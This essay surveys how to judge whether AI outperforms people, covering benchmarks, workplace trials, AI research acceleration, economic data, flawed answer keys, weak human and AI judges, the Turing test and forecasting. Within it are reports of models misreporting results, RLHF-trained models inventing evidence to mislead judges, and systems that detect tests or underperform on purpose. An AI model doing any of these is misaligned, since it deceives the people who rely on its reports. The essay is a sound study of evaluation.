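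*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmark results and ordinary work with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's ratios imply that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about 12 minutes in the OpenAI data and 9 minutes in the Google data. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer. Real requests can be vague or impossible, so some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability. Still, an employer cannot decide how much work to hand over to AI from estimates that differ this much.

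METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks taken from Epoch's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders scored the models against requirements based on what Epoch expects of its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

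*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Some of the failures were serious. While running a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these empty results as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

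In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the index. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

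No model passed any task, but a model can meet most requirements and still almost never complete a whole task. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all 20 only 2% of the time. The true figure would differ because real mistakes cluster. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If a test drops the tasks AI has mastered, AI will keep failing it even while taking over more of the work.

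Epoch's standard is also not the same as human level. The people who wrote the requirements know the organisation well, and an equally intelligent newcomer might miss many of them too. To separate ability from familiarity with the organisation, Epoch would need to give outside researchers the same instructions and grade their work the same way.

### Why the measures disagree

The measures disagree partly because they cover different work. Anthropic's own table shows how much the choice of test matters even when they all concern office or freelance work:

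| Model | Remote Labor Index | AutomationBench (business workflows) | AA-Briefcase, requirements met | AA-Briefcase, Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 51.4% | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 42.5% | 61.2% | 1800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 41.4% | 52.0% | 1569 |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 31.4% | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 53.9% | 61.8% | 1611 |

Fable 5.2 does almost twice as well as Opus 5.5 on the freelance projects. On AA-Briefcase, the leader depends on the scoring method. Fable 5.2 meets more of the requirements, but Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher Elo rating.

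The standard for success matters at least as much. GDPval's experts only had to say which of two pieces of work they preferred, so a model's report with a mistake could still win if the professional's was worse. Epoch required the work to be good enough to use without corrections. A model can therefore beat a professional in most comparisons and still need a person to check everything it produces.

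The remaining differences come from how much a worker has to find out. METR scores tasks with programs, so each task must have a definite answer, and such tasks usually come with most of the information needed to reach it. In a real job, the hard part may be noticing that the client's figures are wrong or deciding what to work on. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can mark the results, so scores on such tasks will tend to overstate an AI system's ability at other work.

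The rise on the Remote Labor Index is still impressive, but a system can outperform professionals on separate tasks without outperforming them at the jobs those tasks belong to. It would need to do well on both before anyone could say that it had surpassed people at paid work.

### AI research as a signal

AI research differs from other paid work because success at it should be visible in the speed of AI progress. By Good's argument, a system that outdid AI researchers should speed up its own development. People call this *recursive self-improvement* once AI does much of the work of building its successors.

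Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration in its own work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

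In an interview the following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true if research problems are getting harder, because AI may then be doing more of the work just to keep progress steady. But the October report deserves more weight because it contains measurements, whereas Kavukcuoglu was offering an opinion and has an interest in the company's reputation.

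The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR investigated the company in October and concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research, according to Mowshowitz (2026), who summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for more than half of the increase, so it would have raised the rate to at least about 1.5 by itself.

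Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The published chart also allows other readings. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader fits it well with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A larger model could produce such a jump without any help from AI.

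Asking researchers how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring the effect. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic survey of its staff and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating such effects. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools are now obsolete, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-assessment.

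The amount of code is an equally poor guide. Suppose coding takes up a fraction *f* of a research project and AI makes it *s* times faster. If the work happens in sequence and nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the project's speed. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar point about Anthropic's figures, noting that if other work is a strict bottleneck, it limits the gain from faster coding. Researchers can respond by trying more ideas, but the extra ideas may be worse than the ones they would have tried anyway.

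Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

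This is good evidence that those two models could not reliably match a successful research team. It is weaker evidence that they were worse than a typical researcher, because Epoch chose a method that had worked, and most ideas for new training methods don't. The newer models' results also show that such a test quickly stops being valid. Once the method is public, later models can learn it in training, so Epoch needs an unpublished discovery for each new test.

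Even a clear acceleration in research would not prove that AI had surpassed researchers, since faster computer chips also speed up research. It would be stronger evidence if removing the people made little difference. Research might also fail to accelerate even if AI had surpassed researchers, because a system with better ideas than any person might still have to wait weeks for the computing power to test them.

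### Productivity, employment and growth

If AI could do most work better than people, it should eventually change the whole economy. Economists would look for that change in *productivity* (output per hour of work), employment and economic growth. These figures cover far more work than any benchmark, and nobody can train a model to score well on them.

Economic statistics respond slowly to a new AI system because companies have to try it, learn when to trust it, reorganise work around it and sometimes wait for a change in the law. The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay with electricity. American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned factories around small electric motors. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity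 statistics.

A rough formula shows why the early effect is hard to see:

gain ≈ share of costs × adoption × saving

If AI cut the cost of tasks that make up 10% of the economy by 30%, and a fifth of companies used it for them, the total saving would be 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6% of the economy. Spread over three years, that would be 0.2% a year, too small to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations.

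Hong and colleagues add another reason for the delay. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, which may take as long as doing the task. The system saves little money until it is reliable enough to work alone, and then it can take over a whole task at once. Economic effects could therefore lag well behind test scores and then arrive quickly.

Some measures change sooner. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.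 Spending on this scale indicates that customers find AI useful, but not that it is better than the people who do the same work, because a useful assistant can earn as much as a superior replacement.

Economic statistics might give no sign that an AI system had surpassed human intelligence. A proof of a famous conjecture adds almost nothing to measured output, however hard it was to find. If competition makes excellent work nearly free, spending on it can fall while people get more of it. A developer could also keep its best systems for internal use, and they would then affect the wider economy only through what the developer chose to sell.

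Employment is even harder to interpret, because people can keep their jobs after a machine surpasses them. Suppose computing power is scarce, and an AI system can spend an hour on either a legal analysis worth $1,000 or a translation worth $50. Its owner will use it for legal analysis and pay a slower human translator. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. The translator's job depends on computing power staying scarce, so cheap and abundant AI could eliminate it.

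The statistics can also change without AI surpassing human intelligence. Building data centres raises measured growth before the computers inside them do any work. Employers may blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway because of a recession. A system can also replace people because it costs less. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called *autoflation*, the fall in the cost of a fixed set of projects when the client uses the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI, for each. If AI could do 41% of the projects by value for a tenth of the freelancers' price, the total cost would fall by about 37%, even if none of its work were better than theirs.

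## Why weaker judges misjudge stronger systems

The people who graded the freelance projects and office tasks in the last section were usually at least as good at the work as the system was, but that may not last. A *weaker judge* is a person or program that is worse at a task than the system it is judging. Such a judge can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones.

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim imagines researchers in 1970 measuring progress in computer chess by asking grandmasters to grade each program's moves. For decades, the grades would have put the programs in roughly the right order. By the late 1990s they would have become less reliable, because grandmasters did not always prefer the moves that won, and ten years later they would have been meaningless. Nobody needed the grades, because chess programs could be compared by playing games, but Manheim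 worries about tasks that have no such contest.

Medical diagnosis is one of Manheim's examples. Suppose doctors label 50 of 1,000 scans as cancer, and another 10 patients have tumours too small for any doctor to see. A system that found all 60 would seem to have raised 10 false alarms, while a system that matched the doctors would get a perfect score. The patients' later health would show that the first system was right, but only if someone checked. With treatments, even that may not happen, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them and nobody would find out whether it worked better.

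Judging is often easier than doing, so grades can stay accurate after a system overtakes its graders. They fail when the graders can't follow the reasons for an answer or aren't given any. Manheim expects people to notice superhuman ability in mathematics, where they can check proofs they could not have found. In November 2026, they used Lean to check such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Errors in the answer key

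On many benchmarks, the judge is an answer key that people wrote in advance. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on 6 of them. A system that answers every question correctly scores 94. A person who gets 90 of those 94 right and makes the same mistake as the key on 5 of the other 6 scores 95.

| | Matches on the 94 sound questions | Matches on the 6 faulty ones | Score | True accuracy |
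|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 94 | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| Person | 90 | 5 | 95 | 91 |

The person gets nine questions wrong and still scores higher, because they share five of the answer key's errors and miss only four of the questions it has right. The same happens whenever someone's shared errors outnumber their other mistakes. This is a realistic possibility, because people and models that learned from the same textbooks as the key's author will tend to make the same mistakes.

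Nobody can score above 94 on this test without giving a wrong answer, so a higher score is a sign of shared mistakes or a leaked key. Errors in the answer key matter most near the top of the scale, where testers compare systems with the best people. A weak system that gets 40% of questions right would lose only 2 or 3 points because of these errors.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam shows how a benchmark can accumulate wrong answers in its answer key. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* explains that the organisers first tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. After human review, 2,500 of these made up the public exam.

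When a test keeps only the questions that models fail, the share of questions with wrong answers in the key goes up, and it goes up more as the models get better. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and the models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The test keeps the other 190 sound questions. It also keeps nearly all the faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly doesn't match the key and is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240). If the models solve 95% of the sound questions, it rises to about 51%.

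Human reviewers could have caught wrong answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*, but Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) told them they need not verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later used people and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions. It found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the exam's organisers, did its own check and put the figure at 18%.

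If the 18% error rate held for the whole exam, a specialist who was always right would score 82%. Only someone who shared some of the answer key's errors could then score about 90%, the figure Live Science gave for human experts.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions. Outside experts checked each one, several models tried it eight times, and a second group of experts made the decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, often because experts disagreed or the question depended on an unstated assumption. Many of the repaired questions had a fault only in the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the audit doesn't show that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong.

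The repairs raised models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 33% to 43% on the whole exam, and from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. It moved from third to first among seven models on those questions, but the models' ranking on the whole exam stayed the same.

The faulty key had also made the models look more overconfident than they were. The exam's makers had reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28, because some of the confident answers the old key had marked wrong were correct.

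Models helped to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the repaired key may favour the answers models tend to give, which may account for some of the rise in scores. Some repairs are also debatable. One question described a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece, and asked how often the second model accepts if the two are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips introduce tiny rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory, but the original may describe real hardware better.

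Models can help find errors in easier tests too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave several statistics exams to a group of models and flagged every multiple-choice question on which at most one model matched the key. On a high-school exam, a check of the flagged questions confirmed two wrong answers among 25. If two or more models have learned the same mistake as the key's author, the question isn't flagged and those models get credit for a wrong answer.

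### Persuasive wrong answers

When there is no answer key, people often judge the answers directly. Developers also train models on such judgments, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. If people can't tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, the training rewards both.

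Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the result with two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the first model's answers. They had three minutes for each and could read the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training.

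For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried training with people's ratings of similar arguments and, separately, with general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest available tests, because students in a trial run had usually written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
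|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In one case the judges did worse than chance. The students who judged programs worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds against 540 and writing slightly more tests.

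The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including made-up statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests. In one example, its program passed every test a student wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58% of the full set, but it failed the student's first test.

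Persuasiveness can reverse a ranking. If a system is right a fraction *a* of the time, and judges approve a fraction *t* of its right answers and *f* of its wrong ones, then:

approval = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Suppose judges approve 80% of any system's right answers. If a system is right 70% of the time and judges approve 41% of its wrong answers, its overall approval rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.41, or about 68%. A system that is right only half the time gets a higher rate, about 73%, if judges approve 65% of its wrong answers.

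Wen and colleagues also trained the models on whether their answers were really correct. The models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading task, this training did not improve the explanations, and the judges often said they were unsure. This result matters most for recognising a system that has surpassed people, because it shows that judges can barely notice a real improvement.

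The experiment has limits. The judges were weaker mainly because they were short of time, since people without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions. Both models were also far less capable than those of 2026. The paper lists the question and the two options as the reading model's training input, but not the passage. If the model never saw the passage, it had little chance of becoming more accurate, and inventing evidence was one of the few ways it could win approval. The programming result doesn't have this problem, but it depends on a reward that imitated the students' habits. The reward matched the students' judgments almost as well as those judgments matched one another.

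### AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use AI models instead. Humanity's Last Exam uses OpenAI's o3-mini to check whether an answer matches the key, which is fairly easy. Other AI judges have the harder task of choosing the better of two essays or medical opinions, and they tend to favour their own output.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than a panel of other models did, and favoured answers from other models in its family by about as much.

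Hiding who wrote each answer did not reduce the bias, which was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names. The judges therefore probably favour a familiar way of answering, whether or not they recognise it as their own. Removing the detailed scoring instructions made no difference either.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same tendency in models that judge descriptions of pictures. All the models it tested favoured their own output to some degree, and in 9 of 12 pairings within the Qwen family, one model favoured the other's output. The bias is not universal, though, since models in *UDA* (2025) rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did on one set of questions.

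A model may also rate its answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier studies for confusing this with bias, and measures bias by comparing a model's ratings of its own answers with trusted judgments of their quality. This works only where trusted judgments exist. If a model is better than every available judge, its accurate ratings of its own work look just like bias. The perfect system in the earlier example would rate its answers to the 6 faulty questions as correct, and a panel that agreed with the answer key would conclude that the system was favouring itself.

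A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Five models from one family that all make the same errors are no better than one. The next section covers debate and other ways to get better verdicts from weaker judges.

### The Turing test

The best-known test of machine intelligence also relies on human judges. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

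*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on 1,023 games with 284 students and online workers, whose first results became public in 2025. Interrogators spoke to a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators took it for the human in 73% of its games. Without those instructions, they did so in 36%. That still meets Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time, since they were right in 64% of these games. In a later round of 15-minute games, interrogators took a newer model, GPT-5, for the human 59% of the time.

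A score of 50% means that interrogators can't tell the machine from a person. The 73% means that GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than the real people did, not that it was more intelligent. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk far more often, and usually explained their choice by the style of the messages or the flow of the conversation.

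The Turing test does not rank machines by ability. Interrogators judged ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to be the human in 23% of its games, compared with 21% for GPT-4o when it was not told to play a character. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

A machine with obviously superhuman abilities would have to hide them to pass Turing's test. Turing wrote in 1950 that it would be "unmasked because of its deadly accuracy" in arithmetic unless it made mistakes on purpose. In his sample conversation, the respondent is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about 30 seconds, then gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. In IEEE Spectrum's view, Turing included the error deliberately.

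The same thing happened in the 2025 games. Interrogators were especially likely to be right when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something any AI should know. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not by showing how much they knew. A model that factored a 50-digit number or replied in perfect Latin would have lost.

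Passing the test is therefore evidence that a machine can imitate people in short conversations, and a machine that fails may only have answered too well. Turing also said that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. If a machine could pass as a person on any subject and no person could pass as the machine, that would be some evidence that it had all our abilities and more, but only among abilities that an interrogator could ask about in a typed conversation.

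### Why a score is a lower bound

Even with perfect marking, a low score may reflect the test conditions more than the system's ability. GPT-4.5's two Turing test results differ only because of its instructions. Jones and Bergen chose the character after trying five sets of instructions and seven models. A tester who had tried only the plain instructions would have concluded that GPT-4.5 could not pass. The harness can matter even more, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

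A fair score is a lower bound on ability, because the system might do better with better instructions, tools or more time. More time does not always help, though. On Humanity's Last Exam, models became more accurate as their reasoning grew to about 16,000 tokens, and then less accurate. Testers have to look for the best conditions and can never be sure they have found them. Systems may also detect that they are being tested, or deliberately perform below their ability.

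Testers who search for the conditions that produce the best score can overestimate a system. Suppose a system has a true success rate of 50% whatever its instructions, and a tester tries 20 versions of the instructions, each on a different set of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is 5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 scores will typically be about 59%. The tester should run the winning version again on new questions before treating its score as a lower bound on the system's ability. Leaked answers, cheating and wrong answers that convince the grader can also push a score above a system's real ability.

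Human scores are also lower bounds, since people might do better with more practice, better tools or higher pay. If a system scores 80 and a group of experts scores 75, better instructions for the system would only increase its lead, but another month of preparation might raise the experts' score to 85. To show that a system has surpassed people, testers have to work as hard to get the best performance from the people as from the system.

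## Methods that let a weaker judge rank a stronger system

A spectator who can't guess any of a grandmaster's moves can still predict that the grandmaster will beat a beginner. The judges in the last section went wrong because they had to decide whether each answer was good. Weaker judges do better with questions they can settle, such as who won a game, whether a predicted event happened, or whether two answers contradict each other.

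### Predicting the result without the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a person with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out the plans of a character much more intelligent than the author.

Eliezer Yudkowsky based a principle about machines on this difficulty. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Programmers who build a superhuman chess program therefore lose the ability to predict its exact moves, even as they become more certain that it will win.

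*Vingean uncertainty* separates the two kinds of prediction with a thought experiment. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a probability of 5%. An imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with the same probabilities. Your predictions for the two players' next moves are identical, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas such a move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

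This reasoning assumes that Deep Blue is strong, which people know from its results. A surprising move from an untested system could be brilliant or a blunder. So the principle cannot show that a system is superior, but it explains why judges should look at results instead of moves. The principle doesn't apply to games as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know a perfect strategy.

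### Scoring world champions with a weaker program

Chess champions from different eras never played each other, so no results can rank them directly, and a judge has to assess their moves instead. In 2006, Guid and Bratko did this in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*. They ranked fourteen world champions using Crafty, a chess program rated about 2620, which they thought was very likely weaker than at least some of the champions.

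They took 1,397 games from world championship matches, skipped the opening moves, and had Crafty evaluate more than 37,000 positions. Crafty looked 12 half-moves ahead, or six moves by each side, and slightly further in endgames. It measures the value of a position in pawns, so each player's score is:

average loss = sum of (value of Crafty's best move − value of the move played) ÷ number of moves

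Guid and Bratko left out moves when one side was ahead by more than two pawns, because a player who is winning easily may sensibly prefer a safe move to the best one. They also measured the complexity of each position, treating it as complex if the move Crafty rates best keeps changing as it searches deeper and the alternatives differ a lot in value. The last column below gives each player's estimated loss in positions of average complexity.

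| Champion | Average loss per move | Complexity of positions | Loss at average complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.275 | 0.111 |
| Kramnik | 0.106 | 0.323 | 0.105 |
| Karpov | 0.128 | 0.309 | 0.129 |
| Kasparov | 0.129 | 0.319 | 0.130 |
| Fischer | 0.138 | 0.380 | 0.137 |
| Tal | 0.149 | 0.403 | 0.146 |
| Euwe | 0.178 | 0.355 | 0.175 |
| Steinitz | 0.230 | 0.410 | 0.222 |

José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest loss but also played the simplest positions. Kramnik ranked ahead of him when complexity was equal. Guid and Bratko checked Crafty's evaluations by comparing the two players' losses in each game with the result, and found a correlation of 0.89.

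Crafty also scored five stronger programs in their matches against top players. The programs' average losses ranged from 0.062 to 0.090, all lower than Capablanca's. Crafty, though weaker than the champions, therefore ranked the programs above them. But as with Regan's ratings, the programs may have scored better because they were similar to the program judging them. Deep Fritz had the lowest loss of all, in its 2002 match against Kramnik, which ended in a draw.

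### Objections to the weak judge

In *Computer analysis of world champions*, Riis (2006) argued that the method only shows who played most like Crafty, which would by definition get a perfect score. He compared this to having a tone-deaf judge choose the greatest composer. As an example, he cited a crushing bishop move that Kasparov played against Nigel Short in 2001. Crafty penalised it by more than two pawns and did not rank it among its 20 best moves.

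In a reply published with Riis's review, the two researchers showed how a weak judge can still produce the right ranking. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability *p* and the judge finds it with probability *c*. There are *n* inferior moves, and anyone who errs picks one of them at random. The judge approves a move when both choose the best one or both make the same mistake, so:

approval rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) ÷ *n*

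With *c* = 70% and *n* = 10, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time get approval rates of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. These rates are far below the players' true accuracy, but they rank the players correctly. The weakest player is exactly as accurate as the judge, but this similarity doesn't raise that player's approval rate.

On these assumptions, the ranking stays correct for any judge who does better than guessing among the 11 moves, but a weaker judge needs more evidence. If *c* falls to 20%, the gap between the two best players shrinks from 6.7 percentage points to 1.2, and the tester needs about 19 times as many positions to detect it equally reliably.

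The ranking depends on the players and the judge making their mistakes independently. If the weakest player made the same mistakes as the judge, the judge would approve 100% of its answers, compared with 63.3% for the best player. Errors in an answer key can cause the same kind of reversal when a weaker player shares them.

Researchers can change the judge to test whether Crafty's errors spoiled the ranking. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) found that for players with clearly different scores, a stronger program or a deeper search would probably not change the order. They varied how far Crafty looked ahead, from 2 half-moves to 12, and drew 100 random samples of 500 positions. Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of search depth and sample.

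Guid and Bratko then repeated the work with three stronger programs in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. However far ahead they searched, all three programs ranked Capablanca first, then a control group of the other champions, then Max Euwe and Steinitz. Comparisons between players of similar strength were less stable. Crafty put Karpov above Kasparov, while Rybka 3 reversed that order and rated Bobby Fischer considerably higher than Crafty had.

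Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, accept that the extreme cases seem well established but think the evidence supports only some pairwise rankings at lower levels of confidence. They add that obvious moves reveal little about skill and that programmers may have tuned a program on a particular champion's games.

The scores also have no absolute meaning. Kasparov's average loss of 0.129 measures only how much lower Crafty rated his moves than its own choices, and the number changes with the program and the search depth. One reader wrongly took it to mean that Crafty would gain a pawn on him every eight moves. A method like this can rank players without showing how far apart they are.

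The result is much less certain to extend to larger gaps. Crafty's rating was about 230 points below Kasparov's peak, which corresponds to an expected score of 21% against him. The shallow searches suggest that an even weaker judge can pick out the extreme cases. But champions make many mistakes that a short search can detect, and much stronger players would make few. A weak judge's comparison of two such players would mostly reflect the judge's own errors. The champions also had no reason to please Crafty, whereas developers often train AI systems to win a judge's approval.

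A judge stronger than the players avoids most of these problems, but most fields don't have one. Chess does. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* describes how Jean-Marc Alliot used the program Stockfish, whose moves he assumed were almost perfect, to evaluate 26,000 games played by champions.

### Scoring forecasts

When someone predicts an event, the world eventually supplies the answer, and nobody has to follow the reasoning behind the forecast. A common way to score forecasts is the *Brier score*:

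Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose someone gives three events probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and only the first two happen. The score is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.07. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence get worse scores on average. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.21 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.30 (lower is better).

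The example also shows why it is hard to measure a lead over good forecasters. Someone who says 60% for events with a true chance of 70% has an expected score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse than the best possible. That difference would reach two standard errors only after about 340 such questions. Chance limits how well anyone can do, so even a vastly more intelligent forecaster might be only slightly ahead.

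Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of AI systems with ten of its professional forecasters. Questions include how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus uses its own scoring rule, on which zero means that the two teams did equally well and a negative number means the people did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists these scores:

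| Tournament | AI team's score against professionals | Statistically clear win for people |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The results show that the AI team has improved greatly, but not that the two sides are exactly equal. In the spring tournament, the 95% interval over 99 shared questions ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

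The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. It takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, such as economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time.

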